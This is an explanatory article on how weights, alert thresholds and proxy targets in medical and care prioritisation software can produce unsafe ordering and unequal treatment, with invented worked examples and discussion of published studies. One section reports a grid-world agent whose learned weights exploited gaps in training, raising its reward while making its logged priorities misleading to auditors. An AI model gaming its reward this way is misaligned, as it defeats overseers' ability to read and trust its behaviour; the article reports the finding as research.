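# Automated prioritisation in medicine and care: unequal treatment, unsafe ordering, and the constraints, oversight and audits proposed

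## What does it mean for a medical or care system to have preferences?

Automated prioritisation is the use of software to help decide who receives medical treatment or social care, in what order and in what amount. Emergency departments use it to sort arriving patients, transplant services use it to offer organs, and care programmes use it to set how many hours of help a person gets at home. People had to make these choices long before the software existed, because there are fewer beds, organs and carers than people who would benefit from them.

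Take an intensive care unit with one free bed and three patients who could use it. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Hours waited | Risk of death without the bed | Risk of death with the bed | Days in the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| B | 2 | 90% | 70% | 14 |
| C | 1 | 40% | 10% | 5 |

A unit that admits by arrival time gives the bed to A, while one that admits by danger gives it to B. C gains the most, since the bed cuts C's risk of dying by 30 percentage points, against 20 for B and 5 for A. A manager who wants the bed free again soon would pick A. A lottery would give all three the same chance, so one time in three the bed would go to A, who hardly needs it. None of these rules is neutral. Even admitting by arrival time judges between patients, because it gives all the weight to waiting time and none to B's 90% risk. According to *Admission to intensive care*,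 an article on very old patients, those whom a full unit turns away will likely suffer more illness and more deaths.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sorted eight simple rules into four families: those that treat everyone the same, those that put the worst-off first, those that aim for the greatest total benefit, and those that favour people for their usefulness to society. They concluded that no single rule covers everything that matters morally, so an allocation system has to combine several. But when two rules favour different patients, somebody must decide how much each rule counts, and clinicians disagree about that. *Triage and Allocation of Neurocritical Care Resources During the COVID 19 Pandemic* reports a survey in which nearly all respondents thought that a patient's known wishes (98%) and earlier state of health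 (96%) should matter once intensive care was full. They were more divided on other principles, with 61% wanting to give heavy weight to "youngest first", 50% to being a health care worker, and 20% to first come, first served.

The rule also changes who is admitted. *Improved performance of an intensive care unit* compares one unit before and after it switched from admitting patients in order of arrival to admitting them by priority. After the switch, the admitted patients were sicker, fewer of them died in hospital, and stays tended to be shorter. Sicker patients are an expected result of admitting by priority, but the fall in deaths is weak evidence for the new rule because other things may have changed in the unit between the two periods.

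### The terms

An objective is something that designers want a system to increase or reduce, such as survival, waiting time or the distance a donor organ travels. Operational objectives, such as quick bed turnover, full clinics and short transport, serve the running of the service rather than any one patient's health. They are legitimate, since a unit must free beds to treat new patients, but they can conflict with the interest of the patient at the front of the queue.

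A weight is a number that sets how much one objective counts against the others. A system's preference is its whole set of weights, whether someone wrote them down or an observer can only infer them from the system's decisions. The word does not imply wishes or feelings. A preference is miscalibrated when its weights differ from those that the people entitled to set them would endorse for the situation at hand. Weights that suit a half-empty unit, for example, may not suit a full one. Admission practice does vary with bed supply. According to *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions*, units that usually had beds available admitted younger patients than units where beds were scarce, and their patients more often had either low or high severity of illness.

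A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as when a programme uses the cost of a patient's past care in place of how ill the patient is. Designers often use a proxy without having to believe that it is the right measure. *A Two-Stage Operating Room Allocation Framework for Reducing Surgical Waiting Lists* (2026) describes a model that gives more operating-room time to specialties whose patients have waited longer on average. A hospital could instead weight specialties by the surgical time they demand, which is an operational objective, or by clinical urgency. The paper's numerical experiments rank patients by waiting time because there were no historical records of urgency scores.

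Triage sorts patients by urgency to decide who is treated first. In Britain's National Health Service, it begins when a patient first contacts the service. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* notes that getting people to the right place benefits patients and helps the service run more efficiently. Triage therefore has both clinical and operational objectives from the start. AI is already part of the process in some areas, but little is known about how well it works there.

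Under-triage gives a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage gives a higher one. Both are common without any AI. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US hospitals that used a standard five-level triage scale. They estimated that staff mistriaged about a third of the patients and that the process identified only 66% of the critically ill. The two errors do different harm, and professional bodies sometimes say which they prefer. The Society of Critical Care Medicine prefers over-triage, according to *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria*, which adds that a lot of it can do damage when it overwhelms the service. The Society's position is a preference in the sense above, though it is not expressed as a number.

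Preferences about which patients come first can be described fairly well in words, though software usually needs them as numbers. The American Medical Association's guidance, *Allocating limited health care resources*, gives first priority to patients whom treatment would save from premature death or an extremely poor outcome, and then to those whose quality of life would change most. Where patients do not differ substantially, it calls for an objective and transparent mechanism. A lottery could be one, and *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, 2026) mentions it as a fair option for patients with similar conditions.

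### A good prediction can feed a bad ranking

A risk score is calibrated when its predictions match what happens, so about 20% of the patients scored at 20% go on to have the event. Anyone with the records can check that, but no record shows how much risk of death a day of bed turnover is worth, so the calibration of a system's preferences can't be checked in the same way.

Suppose two patients, P and Q, are waiting for one bed. A model puts P's risk of dying without it at 20% and Q's at 5%, and suppose both figures are exactly right. The hospital also scores each patient from 0 to 1 for how soon the bed would be free again, and P gets 0.3 while Q gets 0.9. The software ranks patients by

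score = w × risk + (1 − w) × turnover.

With w at 0.5, Q scores 0.475 and P scores 0.25, so Q goes first despite having a quarter of P's risk. The order flips only when w rises above 0.8. Retraining the risk model would not help, because nothing is wrong with it.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, draw the same line for a yes-or-no decision, whether to send a patient to the emergency department. Let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed emergency. Sending the patient in has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an unnecessary visit. The cheaper choice is to send the patient whenever

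p > cost of unnecessary visit ÷ (cost of unnecessary visit + cost of missed emergency).

If a missed emergency counts ten times as much as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for advising a visit is a one in eleven chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If the unnecessary visit counts ten times as much, the threshold is about 91%. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency can therefore give opposite advice without either making a medical mistake, because they disagree about how bad each error is.

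A system can also produce roughly the trade-off a hospital wants when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Most of the language models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities but ranked patients well by risk. A hospital using such a model can choose its threshold from a sample of locally reviewed cases, and this works as long as the ranking stays informative and the relationship between estimated risk and real outcomes doesn't change.

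### Where the weights sit

Prioritisation software comes in several kinds, and they differ in how easily an outsider can find the weights.

A system's preferences are easiest to read when it uses a fixed points formula, which multiplies each measured quantity by a published weight and adds up the results. The points systems for sharing donor organs in the United States work this way, and so do bedside scores such as NEWS2, which adds points for breathing rate, pulse and other vital signs. Optimisation models can be just as open. *Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization* (2026) sets out a sum of three objectives, epidemic control, cost and fairness, with "policy weights" that add up to one. Publishing the formula lets readers catch mistakes. The printed version, presumably missing a sign, minimises the sum but scores perfect fairness as 1 and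 gross inequality near 0, so taken literally, a larger fairness weight would push towards a less equal allocation.

In a risk prediction model, the most important value judgement is made before any numbers are fitted, when somebody chooses the outcome to predict. The model learns from past records to forecast that outcome, such as death within a month or next year's spending, and the service then ranks patients by the forecast. The model may contain thousands of fitted numbers, but these only measure how well each piece of information predicts the chosen outcome. A service that ranks people by predicted spending gives full weight to costs that somebody will pay and none to illness that goes untreated, though this weighting is not written in the code.

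Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no list of weights. Any trade-offs they make are implicit in their training. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes the value frameworks in clinical models as opaque to the physicians who use them and to patients. It separates allocative values, which concern the distribution of resources and business models, from individual-care values, such as a patient's tolerance for risk. Patients have good reason to want to know which kind shaped the advice they receive.

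Researchers can partly infer these weights from a model's behaviour. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a triage recommendation in another, using 1,248 variants of written cases. They then calculated how much weight on missed emergencies, relative to needless visits, best fitted the recommendations. When the prompt stated no priority, the implied ratio favoured safety moderately to strongly. It varied between models and with the reasoning setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. A hospital could therefore unintentionally alter its trade-off between missed emergencies and crowded waiting rooms by changing a technical setting. The method measures decisions against the probabilities that the model itself states. If those are badly calibrated, the ratio describes how the model's two answers fit together,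 rather than how many real needless visits it would accept to avoid one real missed emergency.

Medicine has no agreed standard for judging whether such weights are right. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common framework in medical ethics that names four values and deliberately leaves them unranked: respect for the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. When the researchers put 50 dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 language models, the physicians often disagreed with one another, while each model tended to give the same recommendation every time. Most models' implied priorities fell within the range found among the physicians, but a widely used model can apply its priorities to far more patients than a single doctor with strong views could see.

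Reinforcement learning is the remaining kind. The software learns which actions to take from rewards, which are numbers that score the results. When there are several objectives, the designer usually gives each a weight and combines them into one reward. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care system whose reward is 0.7 times a survival term plus 0.3 times a term for short stays. The weights are visible before training, but training fixes them in the system, so a hospital that later wants 0.5 and 0.5 has to train a new one.

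Bansal and Sharma tested an alternative in which a clinician supplies the weights at the moment of use. They trained several such systems on past intensive care records and estimated how well each would have done, without treating any patients. Their favoured system adjusted to the weights it received, but the estimates of its performance are uncertain. By one measure, with all the weight on survival, it scored 0.913 with a confidence interval 0.62 wide. By the other measure, a system trained once on equal weights beat it whenever survival carried 80% of the weight or more. Adjustable weights are therefore feasible in software, but whether they would improve care is still unknown.

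### The claim about medical and care systems

The software can also produce the weights itself. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a function that takes the current situation and returns a new set of weights that add up to one. They call it an "emotional preference", after a psychological theory in which emotions shift the priority of competing goals, and say they do not mean subjective feeling. The system learns the function by pursuing one higher goal, so no person specifies when safety should outrank efficiency. But the weights appear as numbers at every step, and a person can log and read them.

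In an appendix on ethics, Liu and colleagues list medicine and care among the possible settings for systems with preferences. They write that explicit preferences may make human auditing easier by exposing trade-offs among competing operational objectives, but that incorrect preferences "could produce inappropriate prioritization, unequal treatment, or unsafe behavior". They conclude that such systems require domain-specific constraints and human oversight.

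Liu and colleagues offer this as a note on possible uses and risks, and their experiments do not test it. The experiments took place entirely in simulated grid worlds. In the simpler one, a software agent gathers fruit and batteries on a board of nine squares and tries not to run out of energy. The experiments involved no patients, clinicians or medical records, and Liu and colleagues say the results do not establish safety or fairness in real use.

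Some parts of the claim are more certain than others. P and Q show, almost by arithmetic alone, that a wrong weight can put the wrong patient first. Learning how often this happens, and to whom, requires studying actual hospitals and care programmes. Whether the weights help with auditing, as promised, depends on which objectives the system includes. If a system trades bed turnover against full clinics and logs every weight, an auditor can read the whole log and learn nothing about the danger to patients, because an omitted objective has a weight of zero and no entry in the log. Constraints and oversight may be obviously necessary, but that is not evidence that they work.

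## How does a wrong weight become a wrong order of patients?

A ranking formula with three objectives works in the same way as the one for P and Q:

total = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × benefit + w₃ × throughput.

Urgency is how soon the patient needs treatment, benefit is how much the treatment would help, and throughput is how quickly the patient would free the bed. Take three new patients, A, B and C, also with invented figures. The urgency-led weights for urgency, benefit and throughput are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the throughput-led weights are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40.

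| Patient | Urgency | Benefit | Throughput | Total, urgency-led weights | Total, throughput-led weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.505 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.595 |

With the urgency-led weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65 and goes first. The throughput-led weights reverse the whole order, although the patients are the same and their scores on each objective are still correct. Only the relative weight of the objectives has changed. One point of urgency counts as much as 2.5 points of throughput under the urgency-led weights, but less than 0.9 points under the throughput-led weights.

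A would lose the bed after a much smaller change. If the weights move steadily from the urgency-led set to the throughput-led set, B overtakes A once the throughput weight passes about 0.29. C passes A at about 0.34 and takes first place at about 0.39. A manager might consider raising the throughput weight from 0.20 to 0.30 a minor adjustment, but it would put B ahead of A.

The order can also change if the weights stay the same. Suppose a programmer halves every throughput score by recording it on a scale from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1. With the throughput-led weights, A now scores 0.485, B 0.47 and C 0.395, so A ranks first again. A reader therefore can't tell much from a list of weights without knowing what one point of each score stands for.

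### An alert threshold is also a preference

Plenty of hospital software does no ranking. It estimates each patient's risk and raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold. The formula that turns the costs of the two possible errors into a threshold also runs backwards, from a threshold to the costs that it implies. Of 100 patients who each have a 10% risk, about ten will have the event and 90 will not, so acting on all of them brings nine false alarms for each case caught. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) accordingly treats a 10% threshold as a willingness to accept nine false positives per true positive. In general, a threshold t implies

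acceptable false alarms per caught case = (1 − t) ÷ t.

That gives 4 at a threshold of 20%, 9 at 10% and 49 at 2%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies the same reasoning to a patient's own choice. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

The ratio describes a patient exactly at the threshold. Everyone else who triggers an alert has a higher risk, so a hospital that acts at 10% should see fewer than nine false alarms per case. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that, by the hospital's own valuation, alerts do more good than treating nobody when the share of flagged patients who have the event is higher than the threshold. If 100 patients trigger an alert at a 10% threshold and 20 of them have the event, the alerts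 are worth having. If only 8 do, the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of the cases caught.

The number of staff often helps decide the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams how many alerts each possible threshold would produce, what share would be right and what share of cases they would catch. The team then chooses a threshold based on both accuracy and feasibility. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that an intensive care unit agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores 20 patients six times a day and raises an alert on 5% of the scores, or six a day. If a fifth of alerts are right, about five of the six need no action. A unit that will tolerate only two alerts a day has to cut the alert rate to 1.7%.

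A budget like this protects nurses from constant alarms, but it also sets how many false alarms the hospital will accept to catch one case. Suppose a hospital has enough nurses to check 50 patients a day, and the fiftieth patient on the list has a 2% risk. After staff cuts, the nurses can check only 20, and the twentieth patient has a 10% risk. The hospital used to accept up to 49 false alarms to catch a case and now accepts nine, though no clinician decided that missing a case had become less serious. The higher threshold may be the best use of the remaining nurses, since each needless check now takes time from a sicker patient. But a committee that looks only at the alert budget will never ask whether the missed cases would justify hiring more nurses. For palliative care, *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* bases the threshold on the number of alerts the service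 wants and values patients' outcomes separately.

Researchers can sometimes measure directly how many false alarms a rule adds for each extra true event it catches. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares alarm rules for a 24-bed ward of older patients. One rule adds an alarm whenever any single vital sign is far out of range. Over ten days, this addition would catch about one more true event and produce about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. The researchers judged that the rule without the addition had the best overall balance. A ward that acts at a 2% risk, and so accepts up to 49 false alarms for each true event, would have chosen the rule with the addition.

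All of these ratios assume that the risk estimates are right. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) explains that the link between a threshold and the relative harm of each kind of error holds under perfect calibration. Even with a calibrated score, the threshold can be arbitrary. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that a bedside warning system had used a threshold of 0.72 that nobody had derived from anything. Read as a preference, 0.72 means that avoiding one false alarm is worth missing about 2.6 deteriorating patients. The system almost never raised an alert, and it caught 4.3% of the periods that led to a deterioration. A new threshold of 0.153 caught 35.2%. The new threshold came from a formula that balances two statistical measures of accuracy, so its implied ratio of about 5.5 false alarms per case is not a clinical judgement either.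 The paper also lists thresholds that would catch fixed shares of cases, which comes closer to letting a hospital choose.

The rate of false alarms also depends on how one counts them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the researchers counted by hospital stay, 14.5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, or about six false alarms for each true one. But the software makes many predictions during one stay, and counting each prediction separately gave about 24 false alarms for each true one. A committee that approves the model based on the first figure may underestimate how many false alarms nurses will get.

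### Where the errors come from

A system with sensible weights can still rank patients badly if one of its objectives is a poor proxy, as past cost is for illness. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler case from sepsis treatment. Raghu and colleagues had trained software to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, with a penalty for high or rising scores on a scale of organ failure. The software recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so in the records aggressive treatment was associated with high organ-failure scores, and therefore with penalties. The records contained no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated, so the software could not learn that leaving them untreated might be worse.

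The same scale caused a problem in software that decides when to order blood tests. Very sick patients get more tests and often stay very sick, and a test can't reduce organ failure by itself. A penalty on organ failure therefore makes frequent testing look harmful.

Even with good proxies, the weights can be wrong, and this may be hard to detect. Riachi and colleagues discuss a study of when to take intensive care patients off a ventilator. The software used seven weights to set the importance of unstable vital signs, hours on the ventilator and failed attempts to remove it. With all seven equal, its decisions matched the clinicians' 99.7% of the time. With weights inferred from the clinicians' behaviour, they matched 99.6% of the time, although the two sets of weights were very different. Three randomly drawn sets did much worse. The high figures somewhat overstate how well the software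 performed, because clinicians seldom change a patient's ventilator status and agreement is therefore easy. Still, quite different weights can produce nearly the same decisions. Riachi and colleagues suspect that this is because the objectives usually move together, as when a failed removal destabilises the patient's vital signs and also adds hours on the ventilator. A wrong weight can then go unnoticed until the objectives conflict for a particular patient.

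Weights that are right on average can also put the wrong patient first every day. Suppose the people in charge endorse the urgency-led weights on ordinary days and the throughput-led weights during a surge, when a bed that is soon free again can serve several more people. If half the days are surge days, the average weights are 0.425, 0.275 and 0.30. B then scores 0.585, A 0.5775 and C 0.5225, so B gets the bed every day, although the people in charge wanted A on half the days and C on the other half.

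The remaining source of error is situations the training data did not cover. Software that learns from past records has to estimate the results of actions that clinicians rarely or never took. Riachi and colleagues note that it tends to overestimate these results, even when the records come from perfect decisions. Because the software picks whichever action looks best, it will tend to pick the actions it overestimates.

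### Software that chooses its own weights

A hospital could avoid the averaging problem by letting the weights change with the situation. Liu and colleagues built software that learns to do this, on two levels. The inner level is a controller that can act under any set of weights. For each possible action, it estimates how much of each objective will follow, multiplies the estimates by the current weights and takes the action with the highest total:

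action = the a that maximises w · Q(s, a, w).

Here s is the situation, w is the list of weights, and Q is the list of estimates, one for each objective. Liu and colleagues trained the controller on a wide range of weights and then froze it, so it stopped learning. The outer level is a separate network that sets the weights. During training, its only reward is 1 for each step the agent survives, so it learns whatever weights keep the agent alive, whether or not they make sense to a person.

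The harder of the two test worlds is a board of 16 squares with fruit trees, a box of batteries and a danger zone. The agent starts with nine units of energy and uses one for every action. Its objectives are achievement (from fruit), energy (from batteries) and safety. Stepping into the centre of the danger zone ends the run, and stepping into a square around it does so half the time. The agent can also ask for help, which ends the run.

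The agent survived for an average of 14.81 steps with the learned weights and 14.24 with the best fixed weights, which put all the weight on energy. A handwritten rule from Liu and colleagues, which favours energy while a battery remains and fruit afterwards, gave 14.39. In all three cases the standard deviation was more than nine steps, partly because the danger zone ends runs at random. The learned weights' advantage of about 4% over the best fixed ones would be hard to notice in any single run, and it is weak evidence that learning beats a simple rule.

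A network that Liu and colleagues trained directly on survival, without any weights in between, lasted longest, at 16.26 steps. They attribute the difference to the outer network's weights, which can only select among behaviours the frozen controller already has. If some set of weights makes the controller take the best action in every situation, nothing is lost. Otherwise, small mismatches can add up over a long run. Their upper bound on the loss multiplies the mismatch by γ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. They trained with γ at 0.99, so the multiplier is 99, though the real loss may be far smaller than the bound.

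The names of the objectives did not reliably predict what the weights did. Putting all the weight on safety gave the shortest survival of any setting, 9.40 steps. Liu and colleagues think this is because the agent avoided risky squares and asked for help early.

The outer network sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy even when there was no battery left to collect. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap in the controller's training. An agent that runs on energy weights throughout collects the batteries and then asks for help, so it seldom ends up with little energy and no battery to collect. The controller therefore never properly learned what to do in that situation under those weights. Some of the actions it takes there happen to prolong survival, and the outer network, which is rewarded only for survival, learned to trigger them.

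Liu and colleagues call this reward exploitation, since training produced a strategy that increased the reward but that no designer intended. Their explanation is plausible, and a good test would be to train the controller thoroughly on those situations and see whether the odd weights disappear. Anyone reading a log of the weights would wrongly conclude that the agent was looking for energy. Liu and colleagues also warn that the outer network may produce strange weights in situations absent from its training, so missing data can cause errors in the weights as well as the actions.

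### Why one fixed mix cannot serve another

Bansal and Sharma used MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible set of electronic hospital records, to test software that takes its weights from a clinician. Their argument for such software is that a system trained for one balance between survival and short hospital stays cannot be used for a different balance.

Suppose the software has to choose between keeping a patient in intensive care and moving them to an ordinary ward. In this invented example, staying scores 0.95 for survival and 0.2 for a short stay, while moving scores 0.85 and 0.4. Staying wins by 0.725 to 0.715 if survival has a weight of 0.7 and a short stay has a weight of 0.3, but moving wins by 0.625 to 0.575 if the weights are equal. Software trained with the 0.7 and 0.3 weights has learned only the totals, and nobody can work out from a total how much of it came from survival. The totals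 are also correct only if the software makes every later decision with the same weights.

Bansal and Sharma compared three flexible systems, which take the weights as an input, with three fixed systems, which had trained on a single, equal mix. One of the fixed systems imitates the clinicians in the records. The flexible system they favour, PEDA DT, predicts the next treatment step with the same kind of network that language models use. They conclude that flexible systems of this kind show promise.

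Their results are weaker than that. They estimated each system's performance with two methods. Under weighted importance sampling, CQL, a fixed system, beat PEDA DT whenever survival carried 10% to 50% of the weight, though by only 0.002 at 50%. Under fitted Q evaluation, PEDA DT came first when survival carried 10% to 70% of the weight, but it led the best fixed system by only 0.001 at 60% and 70%.

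CQL's scores also look odd. It scored 0.883 by importance sampling at all eleven mixes. A fixed system's score should change as the weight shifts from short stays to survival, unless the system does equally well on both to three decimal places. The calculation may have kept using the equal mix on which CQL had trained, in which case its scores at the other mixes mean very little.

A deeper problem with judging any of these systems from old records is that the records show only what happened under the clinicians' choices. Importance sampling addresses this by giving more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to act as the software would have. Each patient's weight is the product of one ratio per step of treatment: the probability that the software would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the clinicians would. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio is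 1.5, and after 20 such steps the patient counts about 3,300 times as much as one for whom the two probabilities were always equal. A handful of patients can then determine the whole result. Fitted Q evaluation instead learns to predict what would have followed from each action, but its predictions can be badly off for actions that clinicians seldom took.

Riachi and colleagues give an example of how wrong such estimates can be. In the study of blood tests, the researchers used a form of importance sampling to compare clinicians with policies that ordered tests at random. One policy ordered a test only 1% of the time, less often than the clinicians did, yet it was estimated to gain more information from tests. Riachi and colleagues suspect that the clinicians' behaviour was poorly modelled, since clinicians order no test at most moments and a model can easily underestimate how often they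 do order one. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) caution more broadly in *Beyond Prediction* that software that appears to beat current practice on past records may have found better decisions or may have learned a complicated imitation of flawed ones.

The two methods disagree most when all the weight is on survival, which is where a hospital would most want an answer. Importance sampling gives PEDA DT 0.913 and the system that imitates clinicians 0.045, which would make PEDA DT much better. Fitted Q evaluation gives both systems 0.529 and so shows no improvement.

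## How can a ranking that ignores race or income still treat groups unequally?

Software that never receives a patient's race or income can still rank a group too low, because it receives other information that depends on them, such as past medical bills and missed appointments. If one group has had less care than another, its bills will be lower at the same level of illness, and a ranking based on bills will put that group further down.

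### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care over the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

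The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

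Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score because their care cost less at the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient each have four conditions, and their care next year will cost $9,000 and $7,200 respectively. A programme that admits everyone with a forecast above $8,000 will take only the White patient, even if both forecasts are exactly right. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the health system.

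In a simulation, removing the gap in health between Black and White patients raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It never admitted a sick White patient from below the cut-off, so it shows how large the gap was, but not whom a programme would select if it ranked everyone by illness.

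A better guide to that comes from new models the researchers trained on the same hospital's data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
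| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% |

Ranking patients by predicted illness instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected by illness accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending. Avoidable spending matters more for the programmes' aim of saving money, because they save mainly by preventing crises.

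The company that made the original score repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the gap, because the rest of the model stayed the same. But the calculation used past records and counted illnesses rather than people who gained a place in a programme.

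The new index still included cost, and about a sixth of the excess remained, but later accounts sometimes overstate the improvement. For example, *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) says that eliminating the cost-based assumptions successfully addressed the disparity.

Such fixes have had little testing in practice. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from up to November 2022. Only three, including the one by Obermeyer and colleagues, changed the outcome that the model predicts, and none of the 35 evaluated its method in a real clinical setting.

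Outsiders also cannot easily tell how many programmes still select patients by predicted cost, because the software is usually proprietary. Predicting cost was standard in the industry in 2019. Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

A score can treat groups unequally even when it predicts illness itself. SCORE2, a European formula, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers calibrated it to the average risk in each of four European regions. Chakradeo and colleagues cite Dutch analyses in which it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. More representative data might correct that kind of error, but not a score that predicts the wrong thing.

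### Who waits in an overbooked clinic

Patients who miss appointments leave doctors idle, so clinics often book two people into the same slot. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes software used to choose which patients to double-book. One part predicts each patient's chance of turning up. Another searches for the schedule with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

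Suppose a clinic has three half-hour slots and four patients, so two of them must share the last slot. A and B each have a 90% chance of turning up, and C and D each have a 50% chance. If A and B share the slot, there is an 81% chance that both come, in which case one of them waits half an hour and the doctor finishes late. The chance is only 25% if C and D share it, so the software puts them together. When C comes, there is a 50% chance that D comes too, and then a 50% chance that C is the one who waits. C's expected wait on those days is therefore seven and a half minutes, while A and B don't wait at all, because the software gave C a shared slot based on a predicted absence.

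The prediction is related to race because some racial groups miss more appointments than others. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* cites a 2016 study of 44 clinics in which patients missed 23% of appointments overall, and the rate was 1.8 times higher for African Americans. Shanklin and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to low income, which makes it harder to arrive on time and is more common among Black Americans.

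*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) used data from a large specialty clinic and found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The usual objective counts every patient's waiting time equally, so a schedule that always makes the same group wait can score as well as one that spreads the waiting across groups.

The researchers kept the predictions but changed the objective from minimising everyone's waiting time to minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group is expected to wait longest. This eliminated the gap at a similar schedule cost. They also tried methods that did not use race, but none achieved both fairness and efficiency.

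Making the schedule fairer reduced its efficiency only slightly, presumably because a full clinic has many possible schedules, some of them almost equally efficient and different mainly in who waits. Similarly, very different weights led to nearly the same decisions about ventilators. With only four patients, there are far fewer schedules to choose from, and pairing A with C to share the burden would raise the chance of a clash from 25% to 45%.

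A clinic could instead remove income, postcode and employment from the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues expect this to reduce the disparity but make the predictions less accurate, because these facts help to predict who will turn up on time. They recommend changing the objective when the predictions are accurate and changing the prediction model when they are not.

The 30% figure may understate the harm over time. Shanklin and colleagues warn of a loop in which patients who miss appointments find care harder to get, or less worth seeking, and so miss more. The software would then learn from those absences and give the same patients worse slots.

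### When race is in the formula

Some formulas have used race openly. In 2007, researchers introduced a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It used her age and the reason for the earlier operation, and lowered the estimate if she was African American or Hispanic. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, relying on the calculator disproportionately steered non-White women towards another caesarean, although vaginal birth avoids the risks of surgery and usually means a faster recovery.

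Success rates may well have differed by race among the women in the original data. Chakradeo and colleagues think income, education and insurance probably explain the difference. In that case, race was a proxy for disadvantage, and the calculator made that disadvantage a reason to offer a woman less choice. Its developers removed race in 2021.

A race term also delayed kidney transplants in the United States, even though the rule that gave patients priority for time spent waiting did not mention race. An adult who is not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time only when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a formula in wide use from 2009 multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose result would otherwise be 18 therefore got 20.9 and could not start building up waiting time,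 while a White patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test could. If kidney function falls by two points a year, the multiplier delays the start by well over a year.

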